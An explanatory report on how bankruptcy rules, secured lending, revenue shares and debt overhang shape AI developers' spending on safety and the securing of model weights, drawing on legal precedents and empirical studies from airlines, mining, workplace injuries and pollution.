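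Courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can keep a licence that it is not allowed to transfer. Suppose a developer needs a non-exclusive patent licence and plans to stay in business. Courts in Delaware and California may refuse to let it keep the licence without the patent owner's consent, even if it has no plan to transfer the licence. A court in Texas would probably let it keep the licence without that consent. Morgan Lewis recommends checking the local rule before filing. A large company can often choose where to file, and the patent owner can demand a higher price for its consent in a state where it could stop the company from keeping the licence.

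A developer's licences to its customers may outlast its business. If the developer rejects a customer's licence to its models, section 365 generally lets the customer keep using the technology for the rest of the term, as long as the customer keeps paying. A cloud company with such a licence might therefore still hold a copy of the weights after the developer's security team has left.

The failure of Builder.ai illustrates a more basic problem for buyers, which is finding out whether the technology exists. The company sold what it called AI-assisted app development, but critics alleged that human programmers did much of the work. Chafetz and colleagues recommend bringing in technical experts early to check such claims, since creditors can't recover money by selling a model that was never built. Morgan Lewis gives a different case name, number and filing date for Builder.ai than Chafetz and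 colleagues do, so anyone citing the case should check the Delaware court's records before doing so.

### Safety duties after a sale

A buyer must follow any safety laws that cover it, but it is usually not bound by the seller's voluntary promises. If a developer had promised to test every new version of a model for dangerous abilities, the buyer could stop testing unless the sale contract required it. Creditors have little reason to ask for that term if it lowers the price. Suppose one company bids $10 billion and agrees to keep the safety team, while another bids $11 billion without agreeing to keep it. The extra $1 billion would raise payments to unsecured creditors by 1 cent on the dollar.

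Judges do not have to approve the highest bid, and a developer could argue that the lower one was better overall because that bidder was more likely to win regulators' approval or avoid lawsuits. A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic could also cite its duty to consider people outside the company. It is unclear how much weight a court would give that duty when creditors were losing money.

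Chapter 3 of the Bankruptcy Code (U.S. Code, 2024) provides for a consumer privacy ombudsman and a patient care ombudsman, but no equivalent for AI safety. If a developer wanted to sell customers' chat records in breach of its privacy policy, the court could get independent advice about the customers' privacy, but nobody would have the specific job of advising it on whether the buyer could keep a dangerous model from being stolen.

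### The cost of securing dangerous weights

A bankrupt developer should usually be able to pay for security on model weights that it plans to sell. Section 503 of the Bankruptcy Code treats the necessary costs of preserving a company's property as costs of the bankruptcy case, which are paid before unsecured claims. Creditors also have reason to accept this spending, because trade-secret law protects weights only while they stay secret, and a buyer would pay much less for a model that anyone could download.

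An old model with no buyer is a harder case, especially if tests have shown that it could help people make weapons. Section 554 lets a bankrupt company abandon property that is a burden or worth very little, so someone trying to save money for creditors might stop paying for the model's storage account and security staff.

The closest precedent is Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection, which the Supreme Court decided 5–4 in 1986. Quanta Resources, a waste-oil company, went bankrupt with thousands of gallons of toxic oil at sites in New York and New Jersey. Its trustee abandoned the New York site, removed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. The Court held that a trustee could not abandon property in breach of a law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards".

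To use Midlantic, a regulator would need a law requiring the developer to secure its weights. California's SB 53 comes close, because it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased models. But the developer writes the framework, and a court might find its promises too vague to enforce. The regulator would also need evidence of a specific danger, such as test results for the developer's model. Many lower courts have read Midlantic narrowly and required an immediate threat to the public.

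A regulator that won on both points would still have to establish who pays. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Quanta's clean-up bill ranked as a cost of the case. Lower courts have often given that rank to work done during a bankruptcy to remove a continuing danger, but have usually treated bills from before the filing as ordinary unsecured claims. Guarding dangerous weights after the filing therefore has a reasonable chance of counting as a cost of the case, but replacing money the developer should have spent on security a year earlier probably would not count.

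In Reading Co. v. Brown (1968), a fire at a bankrupt company's building damaged neighbours' property, and the neighbours blamed the court-appointed manager's negligence. The Supreme Court held that damages for such negligence ranked as a cost of running the business during the case. If careless security during a bankruptcy let someone steal a model and hurt people with it, the victims might have a similar claim ahead of the unsecured creditors, which gives those creditors a reason to pay for security.

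Unlike disposing of toxic oil, deleting weights costs almost nothing, so a court might prefer deletion to years of paid security. But injured people might need the model as evidence, and deleting the developer's copy would not remove copies held by cloud companies or customers. A sensible order would cover those copies too and require one to be kept in secure storage until the lawsuits ended.

In a large bankruptcy, the cost of security would be easy to bear. If it were $50 million in the $60 billion example, unsecured creditors would get 29.95 cents on the dollar instead of 30. Paying for security is harder when lenders hold all the assets as collateral and nothing is left even for the costs of the case. The court can charge a lender for protecting its collateral, but only to the extent that the lender benefits, and a lender gains nothing from guarding a model that nobody will buy. Unless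 the lender agreed to pay anyway, the government might have to step in, as New York City and New York State did when they spent about $2.5 million cleaning up Quanta's site.

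## How a first claim changes what a developer spends on safety

A bankruptcy court may find money to guard dangerous model weights, but a developer makes most safety decisions earlier, while it is still paying its bills. A first claim can affect those decisions by leaving managers without the money for safety work they want to do. It can also reduce what the owners gain from that work, so that they refuse to pay for it even when they have the money.

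Economists developed most of the theory for ordinary companies, long before anyone applied it to AI. The examples below are hypothetical and assume that owners and managers care only about money. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) often make the same assumption in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* to study a kind of worst case, but they do not find it plausible, because many people at technology companies care about the effects of what they build.

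### When the money runs out

Suppose a developer expects $10 billion of revenue this year. It has promised 20% of its revenue to an investor and owes $6 billion in rent for chips and data centres. Other costs take $1.5 billion, which leaves $500 million for safety. The last column shows what happens if revenue is 10% lower than expected.

| $ billions | As planned | Revenue falls to 9 |
|---|---|---|
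| Revenue | 10 | 9 |
| Revenue share (20%) | 2 | 1.8 |
| Rent | 6 | 6 |
| Other costs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Left for safety | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The developer is $300 million short before it spends anything on safety. A fall in revenue of only 6.25%, to $9.375 billion, eliminates the safety budget.

With a fixed payment of $2 billion instead of the revenue share, the developer would be $500 million short. But a revenue share can also strain the budget when revenue meets the plan. If a government added a 5% royalty, the developer would owe it $500 million, equal to its whole safety budget.

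The developer can avoid the cut if it finds $800 million elsewhere to cover both the shortfall and the safety budget. The money could come from savings or a bank credit line. Anthropic could also issue notes to Broadcom to cover some of its chip rent. Borrowing works best if the fall in revenue is temporary. If revenue stayed at $9 billion, the developer would need another $800 million every year, and at 9% interest, each year's borrowing would add $72 million to its annual costs.

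A company could also sell shares, but even a sound one may refuse to. Myers and Majluf (1984), in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information*, attribute this to managers knowing more than investors about what the company is worth. Suppose managers know that the shares are worth $100 each, but investors will pay only $70. To raise $700 million, the company has to issue 10 million shares worth $1 billion, which costs existing shareholders $300 million. Managers acting for those shareholders would sell only if the money paid for something worth roughly $1 billion or more. An AI developer that needed money because of a worrying safety test would face a harder choice, since investors would probably pay even less once they learned the reason.

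A shortage of cash can also make it harder for a developer to delay a release. Rent is due whether or not a new model is on sale, so a developer with plenty of cash can ignore the rent when deciding whether to postpone a release, but one without cash may have to release the model to pay it.

### Sharing revenue but not costs

A revenue share can discourage safety work even at a developer with plenty of cash. Suppose $100 million of safety work would preserve $115 million of revenue by keeping customers from leaving, and that serving those customers costs nothing extra. Without a revenue share, the developer gains $15 million and does the work. With a 20% share, it keeps only $92 million of that revenue but still pays the full $100 million, so it declines. The work would have to preserve at least $125 million to be worth doing. The threshold is about $105 million at a 5% share and $200 million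 at a 50% share.

A 20% share of profit would not change the decision, because the claimant would take 20% of the $15 million gain and leave the developer $12 million. The same is true if the claimant owns 20% of the common shares. The profit share leaves the decision unchanged only if the contract lets the developer deduct safety spending when it calculates profit. Otherwise, it discourages the work just as a revenue share does.

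A cap on total payments can also remove the problem. If the developer is certain to reach the cap, preserving revenue only means it finishes paying sooner, so it gains nearly the full $115 million. If it has an even chance of reaching the cap anyway, it can expect to lose about 10% of the preserved revenue instead of 20%. That leaves $103.5 million, so the work goes ahead. The effect of Microsoft's capped share on OpenAI therefore depends on how likely OpenAI is to reach the cap.

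Some safety measures save money in other ways, and a delay reduces revenue instead of requiring cash. The next table shows how an uncapped 20% share affects four cases.

| Safety measure | What it achieves | Cost to developer | Gain to developer | Goes ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend $100 million | Preserves $115 million of revenue | $100 million | $92 million | No |
| Spend $100 million | Avoids $115 million of damages | $100 million | $115 million | Yes |
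| Delay a release and lose $100 million of revenue | Preserves $115 million of later revenue | $80 million | $92 million | Yes |
| Delay a release and lose $100 million of revenue | Avoids $90 million of damages | $80 million | $90 million | Yes |

A revenue share therefore discourages a developer from paying for staff and compute to protect its sales, but it makes delay cheaper for the developer. In the last case, the developer delays even though this costs $10 million more than it saves, because $20 million of the lost revenue falls on the claimant, who would have good reason to object.

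### A model of safety spending by AI companies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, from October 2026, has the closest published model to this. In it, one company provides an AI model, and at least two competing firms build products on it, such as travel agencies running customer-service chatbots. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates an access fee with each firm. Each firm can add its own safety training before it decides how much to sell. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the travel agency bears the cost.

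The provider still has a reason to spend on safety, since it can charge more for a safer model. But the access fee gives it only part of the gain, and the firms keep the rest. The provider may therefore spend less than would maximise the industry's total profit.

The gap depends on two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, φ, is the provider's bargaining power, which sets its share of the gain. The second, ρ, measures how well the provider's safety data works for the firms' particular uses. If the firms pay a flat subscription and also do some safety training themselves, the provider collects φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount of safety data that would be best for the industry. If φ and ρ are both 0.5, it collects a quarter of the best amount.

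The model has no lenders or revenue shares, but a revenue share is simple to add. If an investor took 20% of the provider's fees, the provider would keep 80% of its previous gain from safety. With ρ at 0.5, its safety investment would fall by 36%, because 0.8 squared is 0.64.

In the model, if the provider does less safety training, customers who already do some of their own add enough to make up the whole difference, so their products are no less safe. If the provider had been doing all of the safety training, the total would fall.

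That result is reassuring for everyday errors, but the model excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency can train a chatbot to stop giving legal advice, but it cannot prevent someone from stealing the weights of the provider's AI model, and it is unlikely to test whether that AI model helps people build weapons. If a revenue share led the provider to cut that work, the firms could not replace it.

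The model also assumes that the firms are alike, that AI does not let one firm drive the others out of business, and that extra safety training does not make the product less useful. The last assumption is doubtful for a developer that has to choose between releasing an AI model now and testing it for another month.

### Debt overhang

A developer with large debts may refuse to pay for safety work because its creditors would get the benefit. Suppose its assets are equally likely to be worth $100 billion or $60 billion next year, and it owes $80 billion. Spending $5 billion on safety now would raise the bad outcome to $76 billion, perhaps by preventing an accident that drives customers away. This is a good investment because it adds $8 billion to the average value of the assets.

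The creditors would collect the entire $8 billion gain, so the owners refuse to put up the $5 billion. With or without the spending, the owners receive $20 billion in the good outcome and nothing in the bad one, because $76 billion is still less than the debt.

Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, explains that owners without debt invest when the result is worth more than it costs, but owners with risky debt may invest only when it is worth more than the cost plus what they have promised to creditors. Myers extends this beyond new factories to maintenance, research and staff training, which all depend on owners choosing to keep spending, as a safety programme does.

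The two sides can solve the problem if the creditors bear some or all of the cost. The creditors could pay the whole $5 billion and still be $3 billion better off on average. Or they could reduce the debt to $72 billion on condition that the owners pay for the work. The table shows the averages after subtracting any cost the owners pay. The last row shows a different decision, releasing without testing.

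| $ billions | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Creditors' average | Owners' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety spending | 100 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Owners pay 5 for safety | 100 | 76 | 78 | 5 |
| Owners pay 5, creditors cut the debt to 72 | 100 | 76 | 72 | 11 |
| Developer releases a model without testing | 120 | 20 | 50 | 20 |

Both sides do better with the debt reduction than with no safety spending, but they may not agree to it. As Myers points out, creditors need to know what the investment is worth, and they can't rely on managers to tell them, because managers get a better deal by playing down its value. This would be a serious obstacle for safety research, because even the researchers doing it find its value hard to estimate. A developer with dozens of suppliers and lenders would also have to persuade enough of them to accept less, when each would prefer that the others did.

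Requiring the spending in the original loan agreement is hard for similar reasons. A lender would have to prove in court that the company had passed up a worthwhile investment, and the evidence would come mostly from the company's managers. Myers thinks "no sane lawyer" would try to draft a general ban on bad investment decisions.

Debt overhang also depends on when the debt is due. Debt that the company must repay before it makes an investment does not affect the decision to invest, because creditors who have already been paid cannot take any of the gain. A cloud bill due next month therefore causes much less debt overhang than a ten-year purchase commitment, even if the cloud bill is more urgent.

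Anthropic is currently far from this position. Its shares were worth about $1.4 trillion at the offer price, so shareholders could lose a lot from an accident and would get most of the benefit of preventing one. Debt overhang would become a problem if the share price collapsed while the company still owed hundreds of billions of dollars in rent and cloud payments.

### Gambling with creditors' money

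Debt can also encourage owners to take risks. In the table's last row, the developer skips a month of testing to release a model before a competitor does. Its assets are then worth $120 billion if nothing goes wrong and $20 billion if the model causes an accident. The average falls from $80 billion to $70 billion, so this is a bad gamble for the company as a whole.

The owners benefit because they receive $40 billion in the good outcome and lose nothing extra in the bad one, which doubles their average payoff to $20 billion. The creditors' average payoff falls by $20 billion. Economists call this risk-shifting, and Myers cites Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who in 1976 described owners' preference for risky investments when a company has debt.

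Safety spending is especially exposed to both problems because it is usually meant to make bad outcomes less likely or less severe. Myers shows that creditors get more of an investment's value when it lowers the company's risk and less when it raises that risk, so the owners may favour a risk-raising investment even if it loses money on average. A heavily indebted developer would therefore tend to favour a risky attempt to build a more powerful model over a security project of the same value.

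A developer has an incentive to gamble on an early release only if it gains something by being first. Askell and colleagues note that being first is not always an advantage, since later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If releasing early would bring in little extra revenue, even an indebted developer has no reason to skip the safety test. Managers may also resist the gamble because they would lose their jobs if the company failed.

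### Harm greater than the company can pay for

Debt overhang concerns losses to the company, but many of the worst AI accidents would mainly hurt other people. A developer takes that harm into account only if it expects to pay for it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. Being liable for the full $100,000 gives that person no more reason to be careful than being liable for $30,000.

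Suppose an AI accident would do $500 billion of harm. The developer has assets worth $100 billion and owes $80 billion to a lender with enough collateral to be repaid in full. Spending $1 billion on safety would reduce the chance of the accident by 2 percentage points, which would save society an average of $10 billion (2% of $500 billion). But the owners can lose only the $20 billion left after repaying the lender, so the precaution saves them an average of $400 million. That is less than it costs, so they decline to pay for it.

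In general, a precaution that lowers the chance of harm by *d* saves society *d* × *H*, where *H* is the harm. It saves the owners *d* × (*A* − *D*), where *A* is the company's assets and *D* is the debt that ranks ahead of the victims. More senior debt reduces the owners' saving but not society's. If this developer had the same assets and no debt, its owners would save $2 billion, so they would spend the $1 billion.

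Owners might even borrow to keep money out of the reach of future victims. A debt-free developer could pledge its chips for an $80 billion loan and pay the money to its owners as a dividend. Victims could not then recover that money unless a court reversed the dividend.

Ranking victims ahead of the lender would give the lender something to lose. If the accident happened, the victims would take all $100 billion, so the precaution would save the lender $1.6 billion on average, and the lender could require it as a condition of the loan. But the lender and the owners together would still save only $2 billion, because the company has only $100 billion to lose. They would reject a precaution that cost $3 billion, even though it would save society $10 billion.

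The lender would also charge for its extra risk. If the chance of an accident were 4%, it would need to collect about $83.3 billion when no accident happened, to make up for the times it lost everything. That would shrink the owners' stake to $16.7 billion and their saving from the precaution to about $330 million. Putting victims first could therefore slightly weaken the owners' incentive to take the precaution. It helps mainly if the lender can check that the developer is careful.

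Safety spending also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, but under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the $1 billion precaution counts as reasonable care and reduces the chance of the accident from 6% to 4%. Under strict liability, it saves the owners only $400 million. Under negligence, it frees them from liability and saves them $1.2 billion (6% of $20 billion), so they pay for it. For this reason, Shavell finds that the judgment-proof problem is usually less severe under negligence.

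Shavell's model treats care as effort, such as paying closer attention, that does not use up the company's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care does cost money, strict liability produces more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's result. Money spent on safety is no longer there for victims to claim, so they in effect pay part of the cost if the accident happens anyway. With a 4% chance of an accident, $1 billion of safety work effectively costs the owners $960 million under strict liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that this discount matters less as accidents become rarer. Most AI safety work costs money, so a negligence rule may not solve the problem.

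The same paper argues that, for a company with large assets, being judgment-proof matters only for large catastrophes. A small developer that had pledged all its chips might be judgment-proof against an accident that Anthropic could easily pay for.

### Reasons a first claim might help

Lenders sometimes want more safety spending than owners do. In the debt overhang example, the lenders gain $8 billion on average from $5 billion of safety work. They could require this work as a condition of the loan and inspect the developer regularly. The owners would pay for the inspections through a higher interest rate, but Myers explains that they might agree because the restrictions prevent bad decisions later, which makes the company more valuable when it borrows.

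A well-protected lender has less reason to monitor safety. The senior lenders on Anthropic's chips can expect Broadcom to make up a shortfall if the chips are sold, so they would probably watch Broadcom's finances more closely than Anthropic's safety tests. Broadcom and the junior lenders have more to lose. An investor who receives a share of revenue would also lose money if an accident drove customers away.

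A lender that monitors a developer closely still does so to get its money back. It may insist on better security for the developer's data centres, since a break-in could interrupt service. It has little reason to care about harm to strangers if the victims' claims rank behind its own. It might also oppose delaying a release if the developer needed the revenue for the next loan payment. Monitoring by lenders is therefore most useful when an accident would hurt the lender as well as the public.

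Cheaper credit can also help fund safety. If collateral reduced the interest rate on a $10 billion loan by 1 percentage point, the developer would save $100 million a year. Managers could spend that on safety, though the loan alone would not require them to.

A new lender may fund safety work that the owners will not. Suppose the $5 billion of work in the debt overhang example raised the bad outcome to $76 billion and also raised the good one from $100 billion to $106 billion. The owners would still refuse to pay, because their average gain would be only $3 billion. But if a new lender provided the $5 billion and ranked ahead of the existing creditors, the owners would bear the cost only in the good outcome. Ignoring interest, their average would rise from $10 billion to $10.5 billion, so they would agree. The existing creditors' average would also rise, from $70 billion to $75.5 billion,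 even though they would rank behind the new lender.

A new lender can rank first only if earlier contracts allow it. Hackbarth and Mauer (2009) find that the best arrangement gives the original debt some priority, to encourage sound investment, but also lets later lenders have priority. A first claim over everything a developer owns can block a later loan that would have benefited everyone.

Customers may also pay for safety. A bank might pay more for a model that is less likely to leak the bank's data, or it might leave a developer after a leak. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that market pressure works better against harm to customers than against harm to other people. It also cites research suggesting that companies selling very similar products may compete so hard on safety that they spend too much on it.

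Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Askell and colleagues doubted in 2019 that most buyers could judge the safety of a complex AI model, any more than airline passengers can judge aviation software. Published test results can help, but customers still have little reason to pay to protect strangers. If the developer owes 20% of its revenue to someone else, it keeps only 80 cents of each extra dollar that customers pay for a safer product.

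### Should secured lenders come first?

Legal scholars have argued for decades over whether secured lenders should be paid in full before anyone else. *Tracing Equity*, an article in the Texas Law Review, lists Douglas Baird, Thomas Jackson and Alan Schwartz among those who think companies work best with a single order of payment. The secured lender usually comes first in that order, with a claim on everything the company owns.

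The best-known challenge to full priority is Bebchuk and Fried's *The Uneasy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy* (1996). They argue that full priority distorts the deals companies make with their lenders and creates costs that the law could reduce by giving secured claims only partial priority.

The accident example shows how such a distortion can arise. If the $80 billion loan were unsecured, the lender and the victims would share the $100 billion in proportion to their claims, with about $86 billion going to the victims. With collateral, the lender collects its full $80 billion and the victims get $20 billion. At a 4% chance of an accident, taking collateral moves about $2.6 billion of expected loss from the lender to the victims. If the lender passes some of this saving on to the developer as a lower interest rate, both gain entirely at the expense of the victims, who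 had no part in the deal.

Under partial priority, the law might protect three-quarters of the secured loan and treat the rest as an ordinary unsecured claim. The table shows who would be paid after the accident and how much the $1 billion precaution would save the lender and the owners combined. The precaution saves society $10 billion in every case.

| $ billions | Lender receives | Victims receive | Lender and owners save |
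|---|---|---|---|
| Lender first for the full loan | 80 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lender first for three-quarters of it | 61.5 | 38.5 | 0.77 |
| Lender first for half of it | 44.4 | 55.6 | 1.11 |
| Lender and victims rank equally | 13.8 | 86.2 | 1.72 |
| Victims first | 0 | 100 | 2 |

In this example, protecting three-quarters of the loan leaves the precaution unprofitable, because the lender and owners would spend $1 billion to save $770 million. Protecting only half of the loan makes the precaution profitable. Reducing the lender's priority can therefore improve safety, but a small reduction may only move money from lenders to victims after an accident, without making the accident less likely.

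*The Easy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy* (Schwarcz 1997) defends full priority because it helps companies get cash when they need it. Even with collateral, lenders are reluctant to lend to a company that is likely to fail, so troubled companies that get secured loans usually have a good chance of recovering. Unsecured creditors benefit if the company recovers. The developer that was $800 million short of its planned spending might be able to keep its safety staff only by pledging its chips as collateral for a loan.

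This is a strong argument for suppliers and bondholders, who want the company to survive, but a weaker one for people whom the developer might injure in the future. Some of them would be better off if a careless developer ran out of money before releasing its next model.

In a follow-up with the same main title, Bebchuk and Fried (1998) replied to their critics, explained further how partial priority could work in practice, and maintained that the case for full priority was uneasy. Neither side was writing about AI, and they disagreed partly about facts, such as how much less lenders would lend if they lost some of their priority. Partial priority suits a developer whose lenders would respond by charging slightly more much better than one that could no longer borrow at all.

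*Tracing Equity* disputes most lawyers' assumption that current law gives secured lenders priority over all of a company's value as a running business. Suppose a developer owes a secured lender $80 billion. The property it has pledged would sell for $60 billion, but the whole business, with its staff and customers, is worth $100 billion. On the usual view, a lender with a well-drafted claim on everything would collect its full $80 billion from a sale of the business. If the article is right, the lender's priority might stop at $60 billion, and it would share the other $40 billion with unsecured creditors, including anyone the developer had injured.

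## What happened to safety in other industries

Economists have tested much of this theory on factories, airlines, mines and oil producers, which have long records of injuries, accidents or pollution. Their studies help show which of the theory's predictions hold in practice, but they can't be used to estimate how much an AI developer would cut from its safety budget.

### Debt and injuries at work

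In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched US government injury records with the accounts of 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009. Comparing each workplace with itself in other years, they found more injuries after the parent company took on more debt. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, injuries the next year were higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for a day were 6.5% higher. A workplace with 1,000 employees and an average injury rate has about 41 injuries a year, so the extra debt would mean about two more.

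The cost of injuries looks unlikely to have caused the debt, because injuries were related to a company's debt in the previous two years but not to its debt in later years. A company's cash made no clear difference when each workplace was compared with itself over time, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. According to the study, this part of the work is not strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

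They therefore also studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety.

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax cut on foreign profits brought home | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer | Less clear in one test that compared workplaces within the same industry |
| The credit freeze of 2007–2008 | Those with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more | Injury rates in the two groups were already moving differently |
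| Swings in oil prices, 2002–2009 | Non-oil businesses owned by oil producers | 8.4% fewer when cash rose | Only 150 workplaces, owned by 19 companies |

These percentages are scaled to a large change in annual cash flow, equal to 14.6% of a company's assets. The actual changes in cash flow were much smaller. The tax cut itself reduced injuries by an estimated 2.4% or so, and the credit freeze raised them by about 2.8%. Quoting 11.9% as the effect of the financial crisis therefore overstates it about fourfold.

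The results from all three events still agree in direction, and the tax and oil results were stronger at companies with more debt. Wardlaw, quoted by The Safety Mag, explains that companies short of cash often end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims", whose value is hard to measure or takes years to appear. AI safety research fits that description at least as well as factory maintenance does.

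The companies cut safety even though injuries were expensive for their owners. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury cost the company roughly $99,000 through higher wages, lost working time and insurance, though they advise treating the figure with caution. An AI developer whose model harmed strangers might bear much less of the cost, and so would have even less reason to protect its safety budget.

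An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found the reverse, that companies with more debt had fewer violations of US workplace safety rules. Its sample was small, and it counted violations rather than injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that a company short of money may cut the safety work that inspectors don't check. An AI developer could likewise run every test it had promised to publish but cancel the research that would have produced better tests.

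### Airline profits and accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) covers 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (its profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was 7.4% lower. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

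This estimate falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. That makes it less likely that the estimate reflects good managers who kept some airlines both profitable and safe.

Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 2–3% fewer accidents, but large airlines' profits had no clear effect. Accidents were too rare to prove that the two groups differed, so Rose also looked at incidents, such as near misses, that caused no serious harm. Small airlines reported 4–8% fewer incidents for each extra point of margin. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, which is hard to interpret because a careful airline may report more of its incidents.

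Rose offers two possible reasons why profits mattered less at large airlines. Large airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may have supervised them more closely. Which explanation is right matters for AI, because the biggest developers can raise enormous sums, but no agency inspects their models the way the FAA inspects aircraft.

A later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 found a more complicated pattern. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. The most dangerous airlines were those close to their target, for which a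 small saving might decide whether they reached it.

If Madsen is right, contracts with sharp financial thresholds deserve particular attention. Anthropic's notes to Broadcom, for instance, become more expensive if Anthropic doesn't meet certain revenue conditions. Managers who expected to fall just short would have a strong reason to release a model before the quarter ends.

### Safety during a boom

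Having plenty of money does not guarantee safety either. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that when world metal prices rose in the short term, injury rates at US metal mines increased substantially and the mines broke more safety rules.

The study's main explanation is that stopping work costs more when prices rise. If a mine earns $1 million a day and the price of its metal doubles, closing for a day to repair a tunnel costs $2 million in lost sales. Although the mine has more money for repairs, it also loses more by stopping to make them. A price rise that gave a mine more cash without making extra output more valuable would not create this problem, and the study found that such shocks reduced injuries.

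A boom can also cause injuries because mines hire inexperienced workers or ask for longer hours, so the increase does not prove that managers cut safety spending. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a developer's safety work is secure just because the developer is growing rapidly.

### Lenders with more control

Loan agreements usually contain covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on total debt. If a company breaks one, its lender can demand early repayment, which gives the lender considerable influence over how the company is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), a working paper, finds that ordinary employees suffered more injuries and illnesses after their company broke a covenant. It attributes this to lenders' pressure to cut costs.

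Companies tend to break covenants when business is already bad, so it is hard in such a study to separate the lender's influence from that of the earlier trouble. The paper also cites earlier research in which closer monitoring by creditors improved how companies operated. These findings are compatible, since a lender can make a company better at repaying its debts while making its workplaces more dangerous.

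The working paper on AI hiring and patents, *Efficient Bankruptcy Bargaining Power and AI Innovation*, studies a shift of power in the other direction, from creditors to companies. In 2005 Congress made it harder for individuals to declare bankruptcy, which left the courts more time for companies. A company could then threaten its creditors with bankruptcy more credibly. The paper compares moderately distressed companies with others, across court districts that the change affected to different degrees. It finds extra AI hiring and patents at the distressed companies in the most affected districts. The hiring result is statistically weak for the full sample of 794 companies, but stronger when technology companies are left out.

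The paper doesn't measure accidents, safety tests or safety budgets, so its findings are not evidence about safety and don't show that weaker creditors would make AI safer. It assumes that innovation benefits society, and it counts a patent on a method for catching a model's errors the same as one on a method for making the model more powerful. The companies that gained bargaining power also took on more debt, and there is weaker evidence that their earnings became more volatile. The paper treats this as healthy risk-taking, but a safety regulator might reasonably worry about it.

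### Protecting parent companies from clean-up bills

The evidence so far has mostly concerned companies short of money or under pressure from lenders. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) tests what happens when owners no longer expect to pay for harm.

The test uses a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling, United States v. Bestfoods. Before the ruling, when a subsidiary could not afford to clean up a toxic site, some regional courts made its parent company pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. The Supreme Court ruled that normal supervision, such as appointing directors and approving budgets, was not enough to make a parent liable. The parent had to have run the polluting site itself or abused the legal separation between the companies. Other regions already had a similarly narrow rule, so little changed for parents there.

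Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003. Their sample covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. After the ruling, pollution released into the ground rose by 5–9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the other plants. It did not rise at plants without a parent company, which suggests that the ruling caused the increase, rather than a regional change that affected all plants.

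The plants became 15–17% less likely to change their equipment or production process in ways that reduce pollution, while their output and employment did not rise. Their use of cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping, did not change. The increase in pollution was concentrated among financially weak subsidiaries and those whose parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Owners of healthy subsidiaries gained little from the ruling, because a subsidiary that can afford its own clean-up must still pay for it.

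The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. About 85% of the observations record no ground pollution, so the study adds one to each figure before taking its logarithm. *Count (and count-like) data in finance* (Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw, 2022) shows that this common method produces numbers with no natural meaning and can even get the direction wrong. But the finding that plants did less to prevent pollution does not depend on the method, because it comes from yes-or-no records of what each plant did. The study compares only eleven court regions, although the pollution result holds when any one of them is left out.

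The prevention result is the most useful finding in this literature for AI, because it measures precautions directly. Injury and accident rates also depend on luck and on how dangerous the work was to begin with.

### Clean-up duties that survive bankruptcy

Courts have sometimes increased what polluters must pay. In United States v. Apex Oil (2009), a federal appeals court ruled that a company's bankruptcy had not cancelled its duty to clean up a polluted site in Illinois. The government had asked for a clean-up rather than money, so the duty was not a "claim" that bankruptcy could wipe out. Companies in the court's region could no longer count on bankruptcy to end such a duty.

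In *Bankruptcy Claim Dischargeability and Public Externalities*, Michael Ohlrogge tested the ruling's effect by comparing polluters in the court's region, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, with polluters elsewhere. He found that companies facing the tougher rule released less toxic waste. The main difficulty is separating the effect of the law from the effect of idle factories, because the ruling came during a deep recession that hit Midwestern manufacturers hard.

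Canada's Supreme Court went further in Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton (2019), usually called Redwater after the small Alberta oil producer involved. Redwater's trustee wanted to sell the productive wells to repay the company's bank and abandon the rest. The court ruled 5–2 that the trustee had to use the company's assets to meet its clean-up duties before paying creditors.

Suppose a producer can sell its good wells for $10 million, owes a bank $5 million, and needs $8 million to make its old wells safe. If the trustee can abandon the old wells, the bank is repaid in full. Under Redwater, $8 million goes to the clean-up and the bank gets $2 million.

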